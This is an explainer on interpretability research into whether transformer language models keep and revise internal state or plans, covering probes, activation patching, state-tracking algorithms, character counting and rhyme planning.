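# Whether language models keep and refine an internal sketch, and how that differs from planning in text

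## What a transformer keeps as it writes, and what would count as an internal sketch

Language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most well-known ones, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a network design from 2017. Writers often keep a rough plan or picture in mind and improve it as they go. Researchers disagree about whether a transformer does anything comparable in its internal numbers or works out the content afresh from the text for each token. The question is hard to settle partly because it is unclear what would count as comparable.

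Suppose a woman imagines a room before she describes it, with a table under the window, a lamp on the table, and a bed against the far wall. Then she decides the table belongs by the door and moves it in her mental picture. The lamp moves with it, the bed stays where it was, and the space under the window is now empty. Her next sentence draws on the changed picture, although she wrote nothing down while changing it.

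To match her, a model would need internal numbers that encode the arrangement, not just the words "table" and "lamp". Those numbers would have to shape the sentences that follow, last through a remark about the weather, and be used to work out the new arrangement when the table moves. An *internal sketch*, then, is a structured representation of a plan, scene or shape that a model holds in its activations, not in the text, and uses in later computation. A list of the furniture that the model writes in its output and reads back is a written plan, not an internal sketch.

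### Five words in a three-layer model

Suppose a small transformer with three layers receives the words *The table is by the*, each one token. The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers (2,560 of them in Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google). This gives five vectors, one per position. Each is the start of that position's *residual stream*, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

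A layer makes two additions to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write them as follows, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. Its value at one position and one layer is a *hidden state*, or activation.

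Attn is *attention*, which moves information between positions. At position five, the second *the*, layer 1 computes a query vector from the stream. It also computes a key and a value at each of positions one to five. It compares the query with every key and converts the matches into weights that add up to one, $\mathrm{softmax}(q \cdot k / \sqrt{d})$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each key. It then takes the weighted sum of the values, and a final matrix maps this sum back into the stream. If the key at *table* matches well, position five now holds some information about a table. The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then transforms each position separately.

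Layer 2 repeats this using the output of layer 1. The hidden state at *by* may already combine *table* with *by*, so position five can pick up in one read that the sentence is about to name a table's location. Layer 3 then builds on the output of layer 2. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), at the first layer the stream encodes little more than which token is present, and at the last layer a fixed matrix can turn it directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Here, *window* should get a high score. This run through all the layers is one *forward pass*. The software picks a token, say *window*, and appends it, and the next forward pass handles position six.

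A position can read only from itself and earlier positions, and it reads them layer by layer. *Information flow in transformers*, an explainer by the blogger nostalgebraist, treats the model as a program with blocks of memory, in which the early layers at a new word have access only to what the early layers computed at previous words. Layer 1 at *window* can't use what layer 3 computed at *the*, even though those numbers already exist. The layer-by-layer restriction lets training process all the words of a text at once, though it seems counterproductive during writing. It also limits how many updates in a row a model can make, since only the chosen token travels from the top of the network back to the bottom.

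### What stays when the next word arrives

Adding *window* changes nothing at positions one to five, because no position reads from a later one. Recomputing the sentence would produce the same keys and values there, so the software saves them in the *key-value cache*. Each new token adds an entry at every layer, which later tokens can read through attention but cannot change.

Suppose the text continues: *The table is by the window. She moves it to the door.* The entries at *table* and *window* still hold whatever the model computed there before the move, because a transformer cannot revise earlier entries. It can only record the move in new entries, at *moves*, *door* or later tokens. The old entries remain available, so a later token that needs the table's location has to favor the newer entries over the old ones.

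A standard transformer only appends to its cache, but some designs can change what they have already stored. Linear-attention layers replace the growing cache with a matrix of fixed size, as *cuDNN Linear Attention* (2026) describes. Every token changes the matrix, $S_t = S_{t-1} + k_t^{\mathsf{T}} v_t$, and a query reads from it, $o_t = q_t S_t$. *Bottlenecked Transformers* (Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues, 2025) adds a second network to an ordinary transformer to rewrite cache entries in place.

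The tokens and the model's weights fully determine the cache, so a sketch, if there is one, could be recomputed from them without being stored in the cache. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this on six models of 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most likely token, and got identical text every time.

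Cached and uncached texts can differ in practice because the two procedures add the same numbers in a different order and so round differently. In *The Illusion of Equivalence*, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026) ran three other models on school mathematics problems in 16-bit arithmetic and found that the texts diverged in every condition. In 32-bit arithmetic the differing tokens disappeared. Their runs went up to 128 tokens, which may be part of why they saw divergence where Qasim and colleagues saw none. Rounding noise is not a plan, and the two procedures remain mathematically equivalent.

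*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this that the tokens are the only carrier of information from one step to the next, since the model could rebuild everything else from them. It compares the model to a person in a room with a whiteboard who may add one word every ten seconds and whose memory resets after each word. *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs* (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024) instead describes transformers as recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from step to step, with no limit on the size of that state. Oomerjee and colleagues use both descriptions in one paper, treating the cache as a function of the previous cache and the new token, and also as a deterministic function of the whole token sequence.

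Both descriptions are correct, but neither settles whether a model has a sketch that it improves. If someone deleted the cache after every word and recomputed it, the recomputation would go through the same intermediate results in the same order of dependence. If the arrangement at *door* came from the arrangement at *window* the first time, it would come from there again. The answer therefore depends on whether a new representation draws on an older one or only on the words, not on whether the older one is stored.

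### Revised or regenerated

Write $x_t$ for the text that arrives at step $t$ and $s_t$ for the model's representation of the room after it. There are two ways to get $s_t$:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, x_t) \qquad \text{or} \qquad s_t = g(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

In the case on the left, the model *revises* the representation by computing the new version from the old version and the new information. In the case on the right, it *regenerates* the representation by computing it again from the text. In the room example, a model that revises takes the arrangement with the table under the window and changes one relation in it. When the table's location becomes relevant, a model that regenerates gathers the sentences that mention the table, gives the latest one priority, and concludes that the table is by the door, without having kept any arrangement in the meantime.

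Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain why behaviour alone so often fails to separate the two. Start from a state $s_0$, apply $f$ three times, and write each earlier state out in full:

$$s_3 = f(s_2, x_3) = f(f(s_1, x_2), x_3) = f(f(f(s_0, x_1), x_2), x_3)$$

The intermediate states have dropped out, leaving a function of only the starting state and the inputs. This is the form of $g$, and the same holds for any number of steps. Sometimes a transformer can compute that function by a shortcut. One example is parity, which is whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. One method keeps a running answer and flips it at every 1, which takes eight steps for eight digits. Another combines the digits in pairs in the first layer, the pairs into fours in the second and the fours into eights in the third. The second method keeps no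 running answer, but both methods give the same result on every input. Similarly, a model that says "by the door" may have updated a table's position in an internal sketch, or may have looked up the last sentence that mentions the table.

To tell revision from regeneration, an experimenter has to change $s_{t-1}$ while leaving the text as it is, and see whether $s_t$ changes accordingly. It should if the model revises its previous state, whereas a model that regenerates $s_t$ from the text would undo the change. But attention reads keys and values, which the model computes from hidden states, so even pure regeneration depends on the hidden states of earlier tokens. A crude edit at *window* could therefore damage the model's record of the word along with any arrangement stored there. A convincing experiment has to change the old arrangement and show that the model can still report the content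 of the text.

### Four tests

The requirements from the room example make four separate tests.

1. A probe can decode the content. The hidden states contain the fact that the table is by the window, in a form that a simple reader can extract.
2. The model uses the content. An edit to that part of the hidden state changes the output in the way the content predicts: the table turns up by the door and, if the representation is a structured scene, so does the lamp.
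3. The content persists. It is still available, and still has its effect, after several tokens about something else.
4. The model revises the content. The new version depends on the old version and not only on the words.

A representation that meets the first three criteria but not the last would still be an internal sketch, but the model would recompute it each time it used it and never improve it.

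Decoding is the easiest to test. Researchers train a *probe*, a small and usually linear model, to predict some fact from hidden states. A linear probe computes $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $g$ turns the raw result into a prediction. Success on new examples is evidence that the fact is present in the hidden states, but Barez and colleagues list ways this can mislead. A flexible probe may compute the answer itself from partial information, or fit noise. As a standard check, called a control task, researchers train the same probe on randomly labeled inputs and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real task. Failure is ambiguous too, because the fact may be present in a form that the probe cannot decode.

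A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe finds. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct with a probe that separates true statements from false ones. The study broke the probe's direction down into smaller features and removed them in groups. Removing features that both the probe and the model's behaviour depended on changed the model's output in up to 27% of cases. Removing the same number of features that mattered only to the probe changed it in 6%, and removing random ones changed it in 1%. A model can also use information that probes can barely read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), a study of image transformers that count objects, found that changing some middle-layer states flipped the model's answer, although probes could read little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes easily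 read the count from the states at the object positions, but changing those states did not affect the answer.

So testing for use requires intervention, and the main tool is *activation patching*. *PatchLens* (2026) gives a minimal example with three forward passes. The model first completes *The Eiffel Tower is in* with "Paris", and the experimenter saves its hidden states. It then completes *The Colosseum is in* with "Rome". In the third pass, the model reads the Colosseum sentence again, and the experimenter replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the saved one. If the answer moves towards "Paris", the saved state carried information that the model uses to produce the answer. Researchers repeat the swap across layers and positions to locate this information.

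In *steering*, the experimenter adds a chosen direction to the hidden state, such as one that a probe has found for "by the door", and watches the output. This needs no second run to copy from. It also tests whether the model uses the information, but less strictly. A hard enough push in many directions will disturb the text, so the effect must be compared with that of random directions of the same size. Barez and colleagues also note that a direction that steers a model towards a behaviour may not be the only representation of that behaviour, or a complete one. The experimenter can instead remove a probe's direction $w$ from the hidden state: $\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^{\mathsf{T}} w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$. If performance drops, the information probably mattered, provided the removal did not damage anything else. If it does not drop, the model may have a second copy of the information.

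Patching has its own limitations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a patch may carry over several correlated facts at once, or put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. A sketch spread over many positions raises a further problem, which Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) worked out mathematically in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Suppose component A feeds component B. Patching A lets B recompute, and patching B leaves A as it was, so patching one at a time never shows what effect B would have if A were changed independently. In an idealised linear case with interactions up to the third degree, such experiments leave 30% of the dimensions of the possible explanations untested with two components and 71.4% with five. The problem may be smaller in practice. In one well-studied mechanism in GPT-2 small, changing the upstream part altered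 the downstream part's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size.

One reading at one position is not enough to show that a model keeps a state. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) argues for reconstructing the whole course of a story, because that shows whether the decoded state changes at the right events and stays the same through unrelated sentences. The paper also warns that a decoder that sees many sentences can do the tracking itself. Even a clean result doesn't show whether later positions carry the content forward or each work it out again. Patching an early state and measuring the effect many tokens later gives better evidence.

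### Two attempts at the hardest test

Two studies from 2026 test cases similar to the moved table, and their results support different answers. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a description of seven boxes with objects in them, then instructions to put in, remove or move objects, and finally an unfinished sentence such as *Box 1 contains the*. They reasoned that if the model had updated a picture of all the boxes as it read, the last token's hidden states should reveal where every object was. They did not find this in CodeLlama-13B. For objects that the text mentioned, probes for the full layout stayed below 30% accuracy (chance was about 12%), while probes for whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90% (chance was about 50%). Probes also failed to read a box's updated contents from the instruction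 that changed it. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model collects the relevant information in parallel once it reaches the question, which is regeneration. But the evidence against an updated layout comes from failed linear probes, which could have missed a layout stored in another format.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, ran the intervention that the revision test calls for. Their main task was to count identical items in a long row. In six open models, a linear probe could read the count from the final token, but editing the count at that token along the probe's direction almost never changed the answer. Shifting the count across all the item positions at middle depth changed the answer in three of the six models. They then took the hidden states of the last eight to twelve items from a row with a different count, transplanted them into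 the model's run with the text unchanged, and let the row continue. The smaller of two gpt-oss models, with 20 billion parameters, continued counting exactly from the transplanted total in 10 of 13 cases. The larger, with 120 billion, did so in 7 of 18, and gemma-4-26b in 9 of 20. Dummy edits changed nothing, so in this task the later state does depend on the earlier one.

Dai and Fan tried the same transplant in gemma-4-26b on a history of objects changing places, which is closer to the furniture example. The reported locations shifted towards the transplanted state in 28 to 59% of questions, compared with 13 to 39% for a dummy edit. The effect is modest and was measured in a single model. But the model still reported the altered step of the history correctly in all 48 cases, so the edit had changed the state without destroying the record of the words. When the model was allowed to write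 out its reasoning before answering, it went back over the text and undid the transplant in 38 of 39 cases.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from a difference in how much the text of each task records. The box stories name every object and every box, so the text is a sufficient record and a model loses little by waiting for the question. Tang and colleagues suspect that these explicit mentions remove the incentive to keep a running state. A row of identical items has no such record, because no single item shows how many came before it. The room falls in between, since the text says where the table went but may never say that the lamp went too.

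## How a state is updated inside the network, and why depth limits it

Suppose the woman moves the table four times. The small network with three layers can't revise its arrangement of the room after every move, because attention in any layer reads only what the layer below has computed. If layer 1 works out the first new arrangement, $s_1$, the tokens about the second move can read it in layer 2 at the earliest, so $s_2$ is available only from layer 2 upwards. The third arrangement takes layer 3, and the fourth would need a fourth layer.

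In general, let $\ell_t$ be the lowest layer whose output contains $s_t$. If each state depends on the one before it, then

$$\ell_t \geq \ell_{t-1} + 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \ell_n \geq \ell_0 + n.$$

The starting state can come straight from the input, which makes $\ell_0 = 0$, and $\ell_n$ cannot exceed the number of layers $L$. So a chain of dependent updates that never passes through text has at most $L$ updates. Mozer and colleagues argue that in a transformer of any size, each new input pushes the state to a higher layer until it reaches the last one. A longer text doesn't raise this limit, because it adds positions but no layers. Running the same layers several times raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

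Writing out intermediate steps avoids the depth limit, because each chosen token is fed back into the first layer. Mozer and colleagues accept this but consider it wasteful for facts that people track without effort. Someone reading a novel, for example, does not have to keep restating how two characters are related.

Depth limits the longest chain of dependent updates, not the number of events. If a table moves twice in a story and a chair moves three times, and neither affects the other, the model can keep the two locations in separate vectors and update them in parallel. The story then needs three layers in a row instead of five. A large model with dozens of layers has enough for many such stories. But it can have trouble well before it runs out of layers, because lower layers can't access a state that forms higher in the network, even at later tokens.

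### A river bank that arrives too late

Mozer and colleagues give a 2025 example from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the prompt, Fred takes the day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When the user asked about footwear, the model gave advice suited to a river bank. The user then asked whether Fred would find an ATM at this bank, and the model answered that he very probably would. Newer models make this mistake much less often.

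*Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) explains such errors as a race between two processes. The hidden state at the token *bank* starts out ambiguous, and the layers gradually resolve it to the river sense using the words about fishing. Meanwhile, the question's tokens draw information from *bank*, mostly in the middle layers. If they do so before the river sense has formed, they get the ambiguous version, and a correction in a higher layer comes too late to affect the answer.

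Most of the tests used Gemma-2-9B. Each item had a cue ("I am holding a fishing rod"), a sentence with the ambiguous word, and two yes-or-no questions with opposite answers. The model had to get both right, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Adding up to five unrelated Wikipedia sentences sharply reduced accuracy. The model's eventual answer became readable at the last token around layer 20, roughly halfway through the network. Blocking attention to the cue reduced accuracy only when it was done in the first half of the layers.

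The most direct evidence comes from Lepori and colleagues, who took the hidden state at *bank* from a higher layer and inserted it at the same position in a lower layer, leaving the prompt unchanged. Accuracy rose on questions about ambiguous words, renamed capital cities, and the gender of people in various professions. The inserted state passed through some layers a second time, which might have helped by itself, but the gain was similar when they held the state fixed across those layers. Random noise helped far less. They searched over pairs of layers for each question and counted it as solved if any pair worked, so the gain shows what better timing could achieve rather than what a practical repair would deliver.

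This complicates the use of probes, because a probe at a high layer could correctly find the river reading at *bank* even though attention at lower layers had already copied different information to the tokens that depend on that reading.

### Eight swaps in three rounds

A model can shorten chains of updates other than parity by combining them in pairs. For example, three cups might start in the order A B C and go through eight swaps, each exchanging the cups in two places.

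| Swap | Places exchanged | Order afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | left and middle | B A C |
| 2 | middle and right | B C A |
| 3 | left and middle | C B A |
| 4 | middle and right | C A B |
| 5 | left and right | B A C |
| 6 | middle and right | B C A |
| 7 | left and middle | C B A |
| 8 | middle and right | C A B |

Each row needs the row above it, so this method takes eight steps in sequence and, in a transformer, eight layers.

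The other method combines neighbouring swaps without first working out where any cup is. Swaps 1 and 2 together send the left cup to the right end and shift the other two one place left. Swaps 3 and 4 do the same, and so do swaps 7 and 8. Swaps 5 and 6 together send the right cup to the left end. All four combinations can be worked out at the same time, in one round.

The second round merges the effects of swaps 1–2 and 3–4. Each pair sends the left cup to the right end, and doing that twice is the same as sending the right cup to the left end once. The effects of 5–6 and 7–8 cancel, so swaps 5 to 8 change nothing. The third round merges these two results, so overall the right cup goes to the left end, which turns A B C into C A B, as in the table. Sixteen swaps would take four rounds, and a thousand would take ten.

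This works because combining swaps is associative: the order of the swaps matters, but the grouping does not. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, call it the associative algorithm and write it as

$$h_{t,\ell} = h_{t-2^{\ell-1},\,\ell-1}\; h_{t,\,\ell-1},$$

where $h_{t,\ell}$ is what position $t$ holds after round $\ell$, and writing two terms next to each other means applying one effect and then the other. After round $\ell$, each position holds the combined effect of the last $2^\ell$ swaps, or of all of them if there have been fewer.

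At the eighth swap, the last round combines the effect of swaps 1 to 4, taken from position 4, with a summary of swaps 5 to 8. The effect of the first four swaps gives the order of the cups at that point, so the final order is a revision of the state four swaps earlier. It doesn't use the order after seven swaps, because position 7 finishes calculating that order in the same round.

### What trained models learned

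Li and colleagues trained small language models, mostly Pythia with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 rearrangements of three or five objects. The models had to give the current order after every rearrangement. The researchers then checked which method of tracking the order the hidden states matched.

If a model worked through the sequence one step at a time, the share of states that a probe could read would grow by the same amount with each layer. If it combined steps in pairs, that share should roughly double with each layer, and the probe results showed this roughly exponential growth. For the patching test, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, ran the model, and restored the original hidden states for the first part of the sequence at one layer. They then measured how long the restored part had to be to bring back the original answer. That length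 grew exponentially with depth, as expected if information about the first rearrangement travels twice as far in each round of pairing.

They found no sign of step-by-step simulation. They also did not find the even shorter method that exists for three objects, which needs a fixed number of layers regardless of sequence length.

Some models had learned a variant that starts with parity, which is whether the rearrangements so far amount to an odd or even number of swaps. Eight is even, so after eight swaps the cups can only be in the order A B C, B C A or C A B. The models computed parity in early layers and used a form of pairing to choose among the remaining orders. A probe could read parity several layers before the full state, and some attention heads (separate attention units within a layer) focused on the rearrangements that change parity. Restoring states from the middle layers produced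 answers with the wrong parity, as expected if the model handles parity separately.

Changing only the order of the training data could change which method a model learned. Pretrained Pythia models tended towards plain pairing, while Pythia models trained from scratch tended towards the parity variant. GPT-2 models split about evenly. Plain pairing generally held up better on longer sequences, but all the models failed abruptly beyond some length, usually not much longer than the sequences they were trained on.

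The test results fit pairing better than the alternatives. However, Li and colleagues note that a matching pattern is necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses a particular algorithm. They also leave open whether models use these methods for situations described in ordinary language.

### What the log-depth theorems prove

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that a similar saving exists for a wide class of problems. They consider regular languages, which are the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise in a single reading. Tracking three cups takes such a machine with six states, one for each order. For any regular language and any input length $n$, they show how to build a transformer with

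$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers that gives the right answer. Turned around, a transformer with $d$ layers can be built for inputs of up to $2^{(d-9)/4} + 1$ tokens. That is about 55 tokens for 32 layers and 220,000 for 80. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which do not follow from this formula.)

Under standard conjectures in complexity theory, a transformer's depth must grow with the input length $n$ to solve the harder regular languages, such as those that track five objects, at every length. Adding width is a poor substitute, because the width would have to grow faster than any polynomial in $n$.

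These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. The constructions also use idealised attention that splits its weight evenly among the best matches and ignores everything else. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects, with the correct answer supplied at every token, and measured the longest sequence each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the construction. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven tokens to that length. They kept the best of several runs at each size, so a typical run would do worse. Still, the results show that training can find solutions of about the predicted depth with this much supervision.

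### How much help training needs

In *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026) measured how many examples it takes to learn such tasks. Their main task was to add up a list of numbers and give the remainder after dividing by $m$. With $m = 2$ this is parity. They compared a six-layer transformer with two recurrent networks, an LSTM and a dense state-space model, which cannot look back at earlier inputs. They searched for the smallest training set that worked, using more than 200,000 training runs.

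The table gives some of their results for lists of mixed lengths.

| Task and training signal | Transformer | LSTM | Dense state-space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, up to 10 digits, final answer only | 549 | 21 | 27 |
| Parity, up to 20 digits, final answer only | not learned | 64 | 38 |
| Remainder modulo 5, up to 20 numbers, running total due at each number | 2 million | 80 | 10 |
| Remainder modulo 5, up to 20 numbers, running totals written out after the list | 1,700 | 68,100 | not learned |

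Lack of depth probably does not explain the transformer's failure on parity. Combining the digits in pairs takes five rounds for 20 digits, so the six-layer model could in principle have used this method, but it did not learn to do so when trained on final answers. It did far better when it could write out each running total and read it back, which let it carry out the steps in order.

Ebrahimi and colleagues also asked whether a model learns one update and reuses it at every length. They added up the examples needed to train a separate model for each length from 2 to $L$, and divided by the number needed to train one model on all these lengths together:

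$$\kappa = \frac{\sum_{n=2}^{L} N_n^*}{N_{\text{joint}}^*}$$

Here $N^*$ is the smallest sufficient training set. If a model learned a single reusable update, training on short lists would also help it with long ones, and $\kappa$ would be well above 1. This was true of the recurrent networks when they were trained on final answers or on the running total at each number. For transformers, $\kappa$ was near or below 1 in every format. When they wrote out the running totals, it was 0.28, so a single model for all lengths needed about three and a half times as many examples as the separate models for each length combined. These transformers seem to have learned a different solution for each length, which is poor evidence that transformers generally learn to revise a state. However, the models were small and trained from scratch on artificial tasks.

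Starting from a pretrained model does not remove the difficulty. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on records of Python sessions. In each session, 64 commands rearranged five items, and the record occasionally showed the current order. As the record showed the order less often, the model quickly lost the ability to track it. Ordinary prose seldom restates where everything is, so training on it may do little to teach a model pairing, even if its layers have room for it.

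### Counting the characters in a line

A more natural case is text that breaks its lines at a fixed width, as many emails and source files do. To predict the next break, a model has to know how many characters the current line already contains, but the tokens it receives don't come with character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, tracks this count.

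In one test prompt, lines are at most 50 characters long, the current line has reached 42, and the next word should be *aluminum*. The word doesn't fit, and the model correctly predicts a line break. The hidden states represent the character count as a position along a curve in six dimensions, so similar counts have similar vectors. When the researchers replaced this part of the state with the average for a different count, the prediction of a line break changed accordingly. Removing it substantially worsened predictions only where a line break was the correct next token. The model therefore uses the count, a small but well-tested example of a quantity that is held in the activations and not written in the text.

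At each token, the model makes at least its initial estimate of the count by measuring the whole line again from the last break, rather than by adding the new token's length to the previous count. Several attention heads in the first layer produce this estimate. For roughly the first four tokens of a line, one of these heads attends only to the preceding line break, and its output represents a count of 5 to 20 characters. Further along, it spreads its attention over the preceding tokens. Once none of its attention falls on the break, its output represents about 40 characters, which it adjusts down if the tokens are short and up if they are long. Other heads make the same switch at different distances from the break, and the sum of the heads' outputs gives the estimate.

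In the first layer, the stream at every position contains only the token itself, so the heads there cannot be adding to a count stored at the previous token.

The second layer repeats the measurement and also uses the rough counts from the first. Five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variation in the count, and eleven heads across both layers account for 97%. The second layer may also receive some information from counts at earlier tokens, so part of the refinement could loosely be called revision. However, the model cannot be computing a running total with one step per token. Each step would need its own layer, so a line of 50 characters, which has about a dozen tokens, would need about a dozen layers, and the model has an accurate count after two.

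Gurnee and colleagues also disrupted the mechanism by inserting the symbols @@ into the *aluminum* prompt without changing the length of the line. Attention heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one attended partly to the symbols, and the model no longer predicted the break properly. In records of changes to code, @@ can mark a place to start counting from, so the error is consistent with the model measuring lengths from markers it finds in the text. Most of the 180 other pairs of characters they tried had only a moderate effect.

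### Swaps in plain English

Oh and Demberg (2026) studied a version of the cups task written in ordinary sentences in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*. Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. After an instruction to swap the items in boxes R and S, the model must answer what Box R contains. It might update the contents of both boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or it might keep the original facts and look up Box S in place of Box R when it reaches the question.

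Activation patching in four Gemma and Llama models supported the second account. Information about the sock travelled directly from its first mention in the text to the answer, rather than through an updated entry for Box R. Patching the final token before the answer had a stronger effect than patching the end of the swap sentence. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size.

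One group of these heads carries the position of the answer in the text. Oh and Demberg took their attention pattern from a prompt in which the answer was in the box mentioned first, and applied it to the original prompt. This raised the score of the rabbit, the object in that position in the original text, by 6.79 before the final softmax. When the source prompt differed only in its objects, the source prompt's answer gained just 0.26, so the pattern had transferred a position but not an object. The result held with more boxes and with an additional irrelevant swap, but these tests did not include a long chain in which each swap depends on the last.

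Tang and colleagues also looked for a chain of updates across the layers at the final token. A model that waits for the question might still work through the earlier operations in order, one layer after another. Probes should then find the older contents of the box in lower layers and the newer contents in higher ones. In CodeLlama-13B, the older states did not peak in earlier layers than the final state. The model also handles removal crudely, by attaching a tag that suppresses the removed object as an answer in general, not only for the box it came from. The researchers used this to predict errors, which the model then made, and cancelling the tag corrected some of them.

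The models regenerate the state from the text when they track the boxes and when they first estimate the character count. In the bank example, each layer revises the reading that the layer below produced at the same token, but later tokens can use the result only in higher layers. Of the mechanisms that carry a state from one event to later ones, pairing comes closest to revision, because the new state draws on an older one. It moves forward in jumps, combining the older state with a summary of everything that happened in between.

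Jumps like this could also explain how some models in Dai and Fan's experiments kept counting from a transplanted total. If a row has more items than the model has layers, the model cannot add them one at a time, but it can take an earlier total and add the number of items since then. Dai and Fan's results do not show whether the models counted in single steps or in jumps.

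## Plans for a word that has not been written yet

A model can often recover cup orders, box contents and character counts by looking back at text it has already read, but it cannot look up a word it has yet to write. If its hidden states already contain that word, and it shapes the words leading up to it, the model has something closer to a writer's plan. Researchers mostly test this with rhyming couplets, because the first line sets the sound that should end the second but leaves the rest of the second line open.

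### The rabbit at the line break

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, picking each word as it came and looking for a rhyme only at the end of the line. But it might instead have chosen "rabbit" first and then written a line that led to it.

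Researchers trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million *features*. Only a few features are active at any token, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing, such as rabbits or a particular rhyme. Researchers can trace which features activate which, then turn features up or down in the original model to check the trace.

The trace led back to the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The rabbit features then raised the score of "rabbit" at the end of the line. In the middle of the line, they also activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the rabbit features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so both the ending and the words leading to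 it changed.

The researchers then suppressed both candidates and added a feature for "green", taken from another poem. They tried this at each token in turn, and it changed the final word only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for example, the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green" instead of "Illuminating the peaceful night". Other results were clumsier, such as a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green". One line steered towards "rabbit" ended in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

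The text was the same in every intervention, and the later words changed with the altered state. The model was therefore using something it had stored at the line break, not only rereading "grab it" before each word. But it had stored a target, and nothing in the experiment required the model to change that target partway through the line, so later tokens only had to keep reading it.

It is less clear how often the model does this. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned. The 70% figure measures how readily the model writes towards a target that researchers inserted, not how often it chooses one itself.

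### Forward and backward planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turns the rabbit example into a definition. A model that has read $n$ tokens is engaged in *latent planning* if it has a representation of a word or concept $t$ that meets two conditions.

1. *Forward planning*: the representation causes the model to output $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$, so $t$ is not simply the next token.
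2. *Backward planning*: the representation also causes the model to output earlier words that prepare for $t$.

A successful probe is not enough to meet the first condition. If a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, but the model needs no plan to continue the series. The second condition rules out cases where the future word doesn't affect the words written before it. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and that may cause it to say "Austin" two tokens later, but it would have written "is" in between anyway.

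Hanna and Ameisen also tested whether models plan which animal to introduce in a story. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces an animal. A probe could predict from the last token of the prompt which of four common animals Llama-3 8B would name, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced the hidden states at that token, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and the original animal usually stayed. Replacing the states at one token may not have been enough, because the information may have been spread over several. But the models also had little need to plan the animal in advance. For example, one sentence introduced "a small, curious fox", and the words before "fox"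 would suit many other animals.

### "An" before "accountant"

Choosing between "a" and "an" is a very small planning problem, because the right article depends on the word after it. For example, "Someone who handles financial records is" should be followed by "an" only because the word after that is "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects, of which 353 call for "a" and 105 for "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so they scored each article separately by recall, which for "an" is the share of cases calling for "an" that the model gets right.

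The five models tested were from Alibaba's Qwen-3 family. All five had a recall above 80% for "a". Where "an" was correct, the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always wrote "a" instead. Recall for "an" rose steadily through the 4B and 8B models, and exceeded 80% only at 14B.

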